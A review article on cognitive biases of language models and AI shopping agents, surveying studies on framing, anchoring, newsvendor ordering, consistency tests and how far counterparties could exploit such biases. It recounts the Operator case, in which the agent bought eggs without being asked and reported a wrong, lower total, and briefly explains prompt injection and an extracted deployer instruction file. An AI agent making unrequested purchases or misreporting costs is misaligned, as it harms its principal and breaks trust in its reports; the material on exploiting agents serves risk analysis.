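# Cognitive biases of language models in economic decisions and how far they can be exploited

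## Biases, rational benchmarks and what it means to exploit an agent

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. A company can turn such a model into an AI agent by connecting it to a web browser, a shopping account or a trading system. The agent can then compare products, haggle over a price or place an order for the person or firm it serves (its principal). An agent has a cognitive bias if its choices depart systematically and repeatably from a stated standard of rational choice. Psychologists and economists first looked for such biases in people, and since about 2022 they have looked for them in language models too. These biases now matter in practice because people let agents shop for them. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's agent Muse within a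 month and a half of its launch in September 2026, and Meta says shopping is its most common use. A counterparty (the other side of a deal) or the platform hosting the deal might learn what sways these agents and profit from it.

In February 2025, a Washington Post journalist, whose account the NZ Herald reprinted, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19, although nobody had asked it to buy anything. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag brought the bill to $31.43, the total on the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page, but Operator reported a total of $19.68.

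Several biases could have affected this purchase. An agent that favours results near the top of the page buys from whichever seller the platform puts there. An agent that compares shelf prices and neglects later charges rewards shops that shift their prices into fees. An agent that leaves a checkout page's suggested extras in place will pay for priority delivery that its principal never wanted. But one purchase cannot show that any of this happened. The journalist suspected that the checkout screen had obscured some of the fees, in which case the wrong total was a reading error. Showing a bias would require a benchmark to judge the choice by and many more purchases.

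### Three benchmarks

Economists usually split rationality into preferences and beliefs. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) follow that convention in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, where rational preferences obey expected utility and rational beliefs obey Bayes' rule.

Under expected utility theory, a chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest sum. Bini and colleagues illustrate a violation with two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put to people in 1979. In the first, you have received $1,000 and must choose between $500 more for certain and an even chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the sure $500. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing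 $1,000. Most people take the gamble. In both questions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Only the wording differs, so the switch is a framing effect. Calling it a violation assumes that utility depends on the money one ends up with, not on gains and losses as such. A principal who cares about the bank balance has good reason to accept that assumption.

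Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose 10 percent of the sellers on a marketplace are dishonest, and a warning flag appears on 80 percent of the dishonest sellers and, by mistake, on 10 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 sellers, 80 dishonest and 90 honest ones would be flagged, so the probability that a flagged seller is dishonest is 80/170, or about 47 percent. An agent that estimates this probability at 80 percent has ignored how rare dishonest sellers are.

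Dominance is the least demanding benchmark. It requires only that an agent never choose an option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested this in a mock online shop by making one listing slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones. When the discount was 1 percent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper listing more than 63 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed more than 25 percent of the time. Both were already older models by then.

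Dominance matters so much for shopping because users say little about what they want. The standard prompt in the mock shop stated that the buyer had no particular requirements and asked the agent to judge what would suit "a typical person". That is not enough to determine whether the cheaper stapler or the better-rated one is the rational choice, because the answer depends on the buyer's tastes. But paying more for an identical stapler is a mistake on any ordinary tastes.

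### Errors, preferences and instructions that look like biases

An agent can choose badly without being biased. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reported on a trial in which the payments company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. A second AI agent played the shopper. It had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them, so the buying agent had to ask for the rest. The buying agents succeeded only about 57 percent of the time, and many bought the wrong product or found nothing suitable. This failure rate is not in itself evidence of bias, because the mistakes may not have followed any consistent pattern. To find a bias, an experimenter has to vary one thing at random, such as a listing's place on the page, hold everything else fixed, and see whether choices shift the same way over many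 trials.

Random error can still be harmful. If agents often overlook small price differences, a shop can raise its price a little and lose few sales.

A bias also does not have to resemble a human one. Bini and colleagues classify each answer as rational, human-like or neither, and the last class can be large. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024), most of the wrong answers did not match the mistakes that people make. GPT-3.5 showed human-like biases most often, but in only 21.7 percent of its responses. Some of the remaining errors are presumably arithmetic mistakes, while others could be systematic errors that psychology has not named.

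An agent can have unusual preferences and still be coherent. Take an agent that prefers a sure $450 to an even chance of $1,000. It gives up $50 on average, but it may be risk-averse. If its utility is the square root of the sum received, the sure $450 has a utility of about 21.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 15.8. An agent that applies this function to every choice is coherent. Its preferences may still be a poor match for its principal, such as a bold investor, and the remedy is to tell the agent what the principal wants.

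Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, is a less clear case of bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, count it as one because losing and gaining the same sum should matter equally, especially when the sum is small. They also designed an experiment that keeps risk aversion out of the result. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, about two invented currencies of equal value, one of which people happened to prefer. The models then chose between a lottery that paid out in either currency and a safe sum in one of them. Risk aversion would make the safe sum attractive in both currencies, so only a difference between the currencies could count as a copied preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih concede that even copying need not be irrational, since a model may assume that people have some unknown reason for their preference.

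Outsiders are most likely to misread an agent's behavior when it is obeying instructions. The company that turns a model into a product (the deployer) gives it standing instructions, which the user normally doesn't see. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes a file of such instructions for Muse, which limits the agent to checking three web stores per request. Neely (2026), in *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery*, adds that the file reportedly has Muse discard listings priced well below the norm for their category. Profound, a firm that sells software for tracking how agents treat brands, extracted the file in September 2026 and cautions that it may have changed since.

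Someone testing Muse from outside would see it pass over cheap offers from little-known sellers and might well record a brand bias, though the underlying model may have none. Running the same model without the file would show whether the file causes the behavior. If it does, Meta could remove the effect by editing a few lines. Such a rule may or may not work against the user, since rejecting suspiciously cheap listings protects some buyers from fraud but makes others miss a bargain.

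### Exploitability

Knowing that an agent has a bias does not tell its principal how much money is at risk. Exploitability is a measure of that. Let m be a model and a a move by a counterparty or platform, such as a price, an order of listings or a choice of words. Let A be the set of moves open to that party. L(m, a) is the principal's loss when the agent faces move a: the value of what a chooser who met the benchmark would have obtained in the same situation, minus the value of what the agent obtained, averaged over repeated runs if its choices vary. Then

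E(m) = sup L(m, a), over all a in A.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds, which in practice means the worst case. The comparison holds the situation fixed, so a shop does not add to L simply by raising all its prices, because that harms rational customers just as much.

The price test in the mock shop shows why failure rates alone mislead. On a $20 item, a 1 percent discount is worth 20 cents, so an agent that misses it 63 percent of the time loses about 13 cents per purchase on average. A 10 percent discount is worth $2, so missing it just 6.3 percent of the time would cost the same. Allouah and colleagues found far fewer failures at 10 percent, but a seller looking for the worst case would multiply the failure rate by the value of the discount, and the largest average loss may come from a discount that agents miss less often.

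E(m) also depends heavily on A. A seller who can only edit a product description has fewer moves than a platform that arranges the whole page, and adding moves to A can raise E(m) but never lower it. If A includes sequences of trades, it may include a money pump, a series of deals that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began but with less money. E(m) measures the worst case, which is at least as bad as any case tried, so each successful test sets a lower bound on it.

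Some biases cannot be exploited, for instance because nobody who stands to gain controls the trigger. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian, in which the strength of the biases changed with the language of the prompt. The shopper chooses that language, so a seller cannot use it to exploit the agent. Bias towards a position on the page can be exploited, because whoever arranges the list controls the trigger. All three of the main models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured the top row, and an instruction to ignore position did little to change this. In Muse's dealings with Walmart, the retailer arranges the list and decides which products the agent can choose from. Manic (2026) points out in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that neither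 shoppers nor sellers can see how the retailer ranks those products. Rijo (2026) reports in *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* that Walmart's own agent goes further, turning a photographed shopping list into a full cart and picking the brand wherever the list names none.

A bias can also have no financial stakes. The cross-linguistic tests included questions about how common certain words are, and no money depends on the answers. A position effect among identical products at the same price costs the buyer nothing, though it may matter a good deal to the sellers. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's currency experiment, the pull of the popular currency weakened as the safe sum shrank from 10 units to 5, which made following the crowd more expensive. If a bias fades when it starts to cost money, that limits how much anyone can extract from it.

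Another safeguard is to check a purchase before the agent makes it. Meta told NPR that Muse asks its user first. Operator was supposed to do the same before it bought the eggs, and OpenAI conceded that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. A working confirmation lets the user stop an unwanted order, but it shows the item the agent chose and not necessarily the cheaper one it passed over. Catching that mistake requires checking the comparison, for example by sorting identical items by price or repeating the choice with the list in a different order.

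Exploiting a bias requires only ordinary prices, ordering and wording, all in plain view. In prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker plants commands in material the agent will read, often where a human visitor would not notice them, so that the agent treats a stranger's text as an order. Developers can try to block injection by keeping data and instructions apart. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite the description of one product in their shop, with orders not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. A filter against hidden commands would find nothing to remove from such a description. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model, although the change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product category and model. It is unclear whether the buyers lost anything, since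 the promoted product may have been as good as its rivals. A seller's gain shows that the agent's choices can be influenced, but L has to be measured separately.

### The first tests on language models

The early experiments tested models that are now outdated, but later work adopted their methods. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic puzzles from psychology. It solved six and made the typical human mistake on the other six, but many of the puzzles were probably in its training text, and reordering the cards in one of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. Binz and Schulz also had it choose between gambles in more than 13,000 problems and measured its regret, the expected payoff of the best option minus that of the chosen one, which is close to L with no adversary present. The largest version of GPT-3 did better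 than chance but worse than people, and it showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in humans, including framing. A year later, in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave ten OpenAI models and a group of human volunteers 150 new trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. People gave the tempting answer 55 percent of the time, a late version of GPT-3 80 percent, ChatGPT-3.5 15 percent and ChatGPT-4 zero percent. Both ChatGPT models remained about as accurate when the experimenters stopped them from writing out their reasoning. Unlike these trick questions, a choice between a safe sum and a gamble often has no correct answer that training could teach. On questions about preferences, Bini and colleagues found the reverse trend in models of the GPT-4 generation, with larger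 and more advanced models answering more like people.

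## Questionnaires borrowed from psychology and experimental economics

The finding that larger models answer questions about preferences more like people comes from a questionnaire, the cheapest way to look for a bias in a language model. An experimenter takes a question that psychologists wrote for people, puts it to the model many times because the model picks its words partly at random, and classes each answer as rational, human-like or "other". Bini and colleagues asked each question 100 times and treated every run as a separate participant. Runs are only loosely comparable to participants, since 100 people differ from one another far more than 100 runs of one model do. On most questions all 100 answers fell into the same class, so the number of questions matters more than the number of runs.

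Their clearest case is Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions, the first worded as a gain on top of $1,000 and the second as a loss from $2,000. Let w be your existing wealth and u your utility function. In both questions the sure option is worth u(w + 1,500), and the gamble is worth

½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000).

The first quantity must be larger if you prefer the sure option in the first question, but smaller if you prefer the gamble in the second. No utility function allows both, so the two answers people usually give are inconsistent.

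Bini and colleagues put both questions in one message, told the model to treat them as separate, and asked for a choice, a confidence level and a short explanation. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the inconsistent pair of answers typical of humans in all 100 runs, while Meta's Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in all 100. The scoring is slightly stricter than expected utility theory, because Bini and colleagues counted gambling both times as "other", even though someone who enjoys risk could do so without contradiction.

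### Preferences and beliefs

The full questionnaire had 16 questions. Six concerned preferences: the pair above, loss aversion, overweighting small probabilities, judging linked choices one at a time, avoiding unknown odds, and being more impatient about near delays than distant ones. The other ten concerned beliefs, and tested, for example, whether a model ignores sample size, expects a run of bad luck to correct itself, or lets an irrelevant number influence its estimate (anchoring). Bini and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 12 models: a large, a smaller and an older model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so all are now several generations old.

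Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three. All four avoided unknown odds in every run. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. The large newer models were about 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer a preference question rationally and about 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Larger size had a similar effect, lowering the share of rational answers by 33 points on preferences and raising it by 24 on beliefs. The evidence on size is weaker because there were only six preference questions and OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which Bini and colleagues treated as the large and the small version.

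Two further tasks came closer to financial work. In the first, the models saw a chart of 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule

x(t) = μ + ρ·x(t−1) + noise,

where ρ measures how much of one value carries over to the next. With μ at zero, as in the experiment, a ρ of 0.2 and a latest value of 50, the best forecast is 10. A forecaster who behaves as if ρ were 0.6 will predict 30. People tend to make this kind of mistake, and so did the smaller models. The large ones were close to the truth one step ahead, but they overestimated persistence when forecasting five steps ahead. A trading agent with this bias would pay too much for an asset whose value had just jumped, to the benefit of whoever was selling it.

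In the second task, six models looked at price charts of 1,000 real stocks and decided how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. Earlier research had found that people invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart are rises. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models followed this pattern more than the smaller ones, which fits their result on preferences. But the smaller models mostly tended to do the opposite. Adding up the coefficients for the main measure gives an effect near zero for GPT-4, slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and positive only for Claude 3 Opus. This is weak evidence that a striking chart could lead AI investors to put more money into a stock.

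### Newly written questions

A larger study, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), replaced the famous questions with 220 new scenarios written with psychologists. It filled each scenario with 25 sets of names and numbers, presented every version at five levels of detail, and tested 45 models for eight biases, collecting nearly 2.9 million responses. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for a very small Qwen model. Most models resisted confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes) and availability bias (judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind). They did much worse on framing and on representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype). GPT-4.1 gave a stereotyped answer in 47 percent of the representativeness cases.

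These percentages depend on what Knipper and colleagues count as a bias. In one of their examples, a player chooses between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble pays 150 on average, and they call the sure choice biased, but a risk-averse player could coherently choose the 100 coins. Their framing example, a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, is sounder. One has an 11 percent mortality rate and the other an 83 percent success rate. Anyone who picks the second accepts a higher risk of death, 17 percent rather than 11, because of the wording.

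Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, wrote questions to catch models that respond to a problem's superficial features. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 80 of these adversarial scenarios, ten for each of eight biases. In one, an asset trades at $200, its issuer announces bankruptcy, and the liquidation value is $5. A model passes if it values the asset at $10 or less. Pass rates were 8 to 18 percent on anchoring and 5 to 15 percent on representativeness, where a glowing story accompanied terrible accounts. They were much higher on herding (85 to 95 percent) and loss aversion (79 to 88 percent).

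If the anchoring result carries over to real purchases, it should worry principals most, because any seller can mention a high former price. But the scenarios vary in quality. In one loss-aversion item, the model is supposed to recognize two descriptions of a bet as equivalent, but they are not. The first is a coin flip between gaining $150 and losing $100, and the second is a choice between a certain $100 and a risk for $150. The paper's appendix also gives the number of scenarios as 80 in one place and 70 in another. The very low anchoring scores are more believable because the same models anchored in Yee and Koh's main experiment, where the correlation between an arbitrary starting number and the final valuation was 0.61, compared with about 0.43 in studies of people.

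### Ordering stock

Most questionnaires count biased answers without saying what they cost. The newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in inventory management, does give a cost. A shop must order stock before it knows the demand, and unsold units are worthless. If it orders q units at cost c, sells them at price p and demand turns out to be d, its profit is

p·min(q, d) − c·q.

One more unit is worth ordering as long as the price times the chance of selling it exceeds its cost. The best order q* is therefore the one at which

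P(d ≤ q*) = (p − c)/p.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) set the price at 12 francs and made demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. At a cost of 3 francs, the ratio of margin to price is 0.75 and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75. Three models played 15 rounds at a time and learned the actual demand after each round. Liu and colleagues compared the models' average orders with those of people in an experiment from 2000.

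| Cost per unit | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 francs | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| 9 francs | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |

People and models both shifted their orders towards the average demand of about 150, and the models shifted further than people when stock was expensive. When stock cost 9 francs a unit, the best order earned an average of about 114 francs a round. GPT-4's order of 175 lost about 84, so its bias cost the shop roughly 198 francs a round. When stock cost 3 francs, its average order reduced the expected profit of 1,017 francs by only about 38.

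The supplier could exploit this just by raising its price. If the unit cost rose from 3 to 9 francs, a rational shop would cut its order from 225 units to 75 and still spend 675 francs. GPT-4 cut its order by only 4 percent, so its spending rose from about 547 francs to 1,577. Liu and colleagues set the costs themselves, and no supplier took part.

The models also chased demand, moving their orders towards the last round's demand even though demand was random and one round did not predict the next. GPT-4 did this about 86 to 93 percent of the time after the rounds where its order had missed demand by the most. People did so 17 to 38 percent of the time and usually kept their order the same.

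### Newer models and reasoning models

Since these studies, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If biases came from hasty answers, these models should be less prone to them, and for some biases they are. The conjunction fallacy is the belief that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. According to the literature review in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-5 committed this fallacy in 18.8 percent of judgments, compared with 58.5 percent for people.

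Framing effects have faded in some reasoning models but remain strong in models that answer directly. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices such as keeping $200,000 of a $600,000 fund for certain or taking a chance on keeping all of it. They described the same outcomes as gains in some runs and losses in others, each in a new conversation. Loss wording lowered the share of safe choices by 27 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, 62 points in GPT-4.1 and 79 points in Llama 4 Maverick. Chandramouli and Gernand also cite Ge and colleagues (2026), who compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame and reasoning models were not. Knipper and colleagues had also identified framing as the bias that reasoning models resist.

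*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), the most direct test of whether longer reasoning helps, found no reliable reduction in bias in any of seven models as reasoning grew longer. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario came in a neutral version and in one with an irrelevant detail, such as a number or a change of wording, and Kraishan measured how far the detail moved the answer along a scale. The average shift for GPT-5.1 was 24 percent of the scale without reasoning and 30 percent with it, a difference that may be due to chance. The test covered only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, though. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on average whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 620 at most, so the results are weak evidence about agents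 that reason at much greater length.

Only anchoring shifted these models' answers in the same direction as people's. The models showed no availability bias, and framing shifted their answers in the opposite direction. This does not contradict Ge and colleagues outright, because a management scenario is a different task from a choice between gambles. A seller could exploit a reversed framing effect as easily as an ordinary one by using the opposite wording, but a seller who relied on textbooks about human buyers would choose the wrong wording.

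Anchoring seems the most likely of these biases to have persisted in stronger models, though the evidence is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites one study of 11 models in which larger and reasoning models anchored less, and another, by Lou and Sun, in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor number. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

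### Correcting a bias by instruction

Bini and colleagues tried to make the models more rational by adding one sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, a technique called role priming. Averaged over the 12 models, rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. These gains are small, given that the large models were giving human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions. Asking the models to answer as a real-world retail investor lowered rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points.

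Roles can create a bias much more easily than they remove one. Yee and Koh measured loss aversion by the smallest possible gain, per dollar of possible loss, at which a model would accept a coin flip. For GPT-4o-mini, this was $1.12 when it played an analytical investor and $3.00 when it played one who finds losses especially painful. In the second role it would refuse an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100, which is worth $75 on average. A company that tells its agent to protect the customer's savings at all costs might cause similar loss aversion without meaning to. The result also weakens Yee and Koh's claim that models are by default more rational than people, because their baseline already gave the model the role of a rational investor.

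Extra information did not help the models that Bini and colleagues tested. On three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, a four-step procedure for computing expected utility worked no better than the single sentence about the rational investor. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The summary may also have cued the human answers and so made the models more likely to give them.

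A formula seems to work better when the problem has a computable answer. In a version of Liu and colleagues' experiment that supplied the formula and set demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4 missed the best order by 13 units when stock was cheap and by 5 when it was expensive, compared with 43 and 100 in the original version. GPT-4o missed by about one unit. The higher demand may explain part of the improvement, since it also guaranteed a profit on every order in the range. Liu and colleagues instead stress that biases persisted after they supplied the formula, and GPT-4 sometimes worked out the right number and then adjusted it, once from 225 to 210.

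Background reading also has uneven effects. Chandramouli and Gernand let their models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. With two cards, the framing gap shrank in all six models, but with four, GPT-4o-mini's gap was 66 points, up from 60 with none. Most of the cards were unfavorable to the risky option, so they could have narrowed the gap simply by making the safe choice more attractive under either wording. Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but with so few items the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

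### Memorized questions, wording and missing counterparties

Many of the classic questions are decades old, and books and websites discuss them at length. Models have probably read both the questions and the answers, which might explain the split that Bini and colleagues found. Texts about belief questions usually explain the correct answer, while texts about preference questions often report what most people chose. A larger model that remembers more of both would then look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is part of the reason for the trend in preferences, but their questionnaire cannot separate the two explanations.

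Anchoring results can depend heavily on the question. GPT-4 answered Bini and colleagues' anchoring question rationally in all 100 runs, while the later GPT-4o passed only 12 percent of Yee and Koh's anchoring scenarios. Bini and colleagues' question is based on a 1974 experiment in which people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. A model that has learned this figure can answer without relying on the anchor. Yee and Koh invented their assets and prices so that no model could have seen them in training. A shopping agent faces a similar task when it has to value an unfamiliar product. Rewording a famous puzzle does not entirely remove the effect of prior exposure, because a model may still recognize the puzzle's structure.

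Small changes in a question can also change how biased a model appears. Chandramouli and Gernand chose to treat a framing gap below 10 points as negligible. GPT-4o's gap fell below that threshold from three cards upwards when they pooled the original questions with paraphrases, but never when they used only the original wording and gave every topic equal weight. In Knipper and colleagues' study, more detailed prompts raised resistance to availability bias from 72 to 87 percent but lowered resistance to overattribution, the habit of blaming a person's character for behavior that circumstances may explain, from 67 to 54 percent. An agent's real instructions are longer and messier than any of these prompts, so a percentage from a questionnaire is a poor predictor of how often the agent will err at work.

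These tests also have nothing at stake. Yee and Koh point out that people show stronger loss aversion when the money is real. A model has no money of its own to lose either way, but answering a question about a purchase still differs from searching a shop, comparing offers and paying.

A questionnaire also lacks a counterparty who gains from the mistake. In the pair of questions about $1,000 and $2,000, the sure option and the gamble have the same average payoff, so a model that switches between them loses nothing on average. To profit, a counterparty would have to make the gamble worse. If the chance of losing $1,000 rose from 50 to 55 percent, an agent that still gambled to avoid a sure loss of $500 would lose $50 more on average. How much a counterparty could gain from the framing effect depends on how bad the odds could get before the agent accepted the sure loss. Bini and colleagues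 kept the odds at 50 percent, so they did not measure this.

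## Tests of whether a model's choices are consistent with each other

A consistency test collects many choices from one model and checks whether a single, stable ranking of the options could have produced them all. Unlike most questionnaires, it needs no answer key, which people can dispute, as they might with the player who took a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth more on average. The model may prefer safe investments or risky ones, as long as its choices don't contradict each other. Kahneman and Tversky's framing question was a small test of this kind, since no utility function allows both of the usual answers. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that the approach suits language models well, because a computer can generate large numbers of choice problems and nobody has to label the answers.

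The simplest requirement is transitivity, which means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in return for A and $1, then B in return for C and $1, then A in return for B and $1. The agent accepts each time, and after one round it owns A again and is $3 poorer. Ten rounds of this scheme, called a money pump, would cost the agent's principal $30.

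### Prices and budgets

Economists can also infer preferences from how shoppers spend a budget at given prices. If you buy one basket when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you like the first at least as much, and strictly more if the other basket was strictly cheaper. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among these inferences. It requires that if your purchases show, directly or through a chain of other baskets, that you like X at least as much as Y, you never buy Y when X is strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function (continuous, increasing and concave) fits them all.

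Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example with two goods and two price lists. If the goods are coffee and tea, it looks like this:

| | Coffee | Tea | Basket bought | Spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper passes up the other basket although it costs $1 less. The first purchase implies that the tea-heavy basket is better and the second that it is worse, so no stable taste explains both. A trader who foresees this and starts with the tea-heavy basket (one coffee and two teas) can sell it to the shopper for $5 in week 1 and buy the coffee-heavy basket for $4. In week 2 the trader sells the coffee-heavy basket to the shopper for $5 and buys back the tea-heavy one for $4. The trader ends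 with the original stock and a $2 profit. The shopper would have saved the same $2 by buying the two baskets in the opposite order.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how far a set of choices is from satisfying the axiom. To compute it, one multiplies every budget by a fraction e and checks which baskets the shopper could still have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected basket cost $4 of a $5 budget, so the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, but Andrews notes that a shopper who violates the axiom can also score 1 if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Money pump indices avoid this problem by measuring the contradiction in money. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper spends $35 on three baskets, and a trader could extract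 $5, $3 or $7, depending on which contradictory choices the trader used.

Being safe from every such trader is a stricter condition than obeying the axiom. Lanier and colleagues state the known result that a set of choices admits no money pump if and only if a quasilinear utility function fits it. This means that at every price list p, the chosen basket x maximizes

U(x) − p·x,

where U is a well-behaved utility function and p·x is the amount spent. A chooser of this kind gives a dollar the same value in every period. Now take a shopper who buys one coffee at $1 and, after payday, two coffees at $2 each. This is consistent with GARP, because the shopper could not have afforded two coffees in the first week. But the three coffees cost $5, and in the opposite order they would have cost $4, so a trader could in theory gain $1. A measured money pump can therefore reflect a tight budget as well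 as a confused ranking.

### GPT-3.5 and the wording of a price

In the first large test of this kind on a language model, the model's choices appeared more consistent than people's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly drawn price pairs. They ran this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods and gave the same tasks to a representative US sample. The test could detect careless choices, since 99.9 percent of simulated shoppers who divided their points at random violated the axiom. The table shows the average efficiency index.

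| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The high scores depended on how the experimenters quoted prices. The original prompt gave the number of units one point would buy, while a reworded version gave the number of points one unit cost, leaving every budget unchanged. With the new wording, GPT-3.5 almost stopped responding to prices when it chose between risky assets, and when it divided money with a stranger it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. Offering 11 fixed divisions of the budget instead of a free choice also made it less consistent. People became less consistent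 too, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model relied on patterns common in its training text, such as splitting things equally.

A seller could trigger this weakness by choosing whether to write a price as "three for a dollar" or "33 cents each". GPT-3.5 is long outdated, though, and newer models may not share the weakness. Andrews adds that tests with two goods and few budgets are fairly easy to pass. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role such as "economist" substantially reduced its consistency.

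### Choices between risky portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models from six developers, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models chose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely returns vary), both in percent. They had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for reasoning. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter, and for the five commercial ones they mostly repeated the questions and counted the answers. They then estimated each model's risk aversion β, assuming that it valued a portfolio at

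V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

Every model was risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. A portfolio with a 5 percent expected return and a standard deviation of 10 scores higher under the formula than one with a 10 percent return and a standard deviation of 30 if β is above about 0.0057. An investor who gave no instructions about risk would therefore get the safer portfolio from Ministral and the riskier one from Qwen.

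These estimates also depend on wording. Under two other phrasings of the same question, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, low enough to switch it to the riskier portfolio. A more compact layout cut Llama 3.1 8B's β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which changed it from cautious to almost indifferent to risk. A single estimate of a model's risk aversion is therefore of limited use to whoever the model acts for, and a platform that controls the layout may be able to change how risk-averse the model is.

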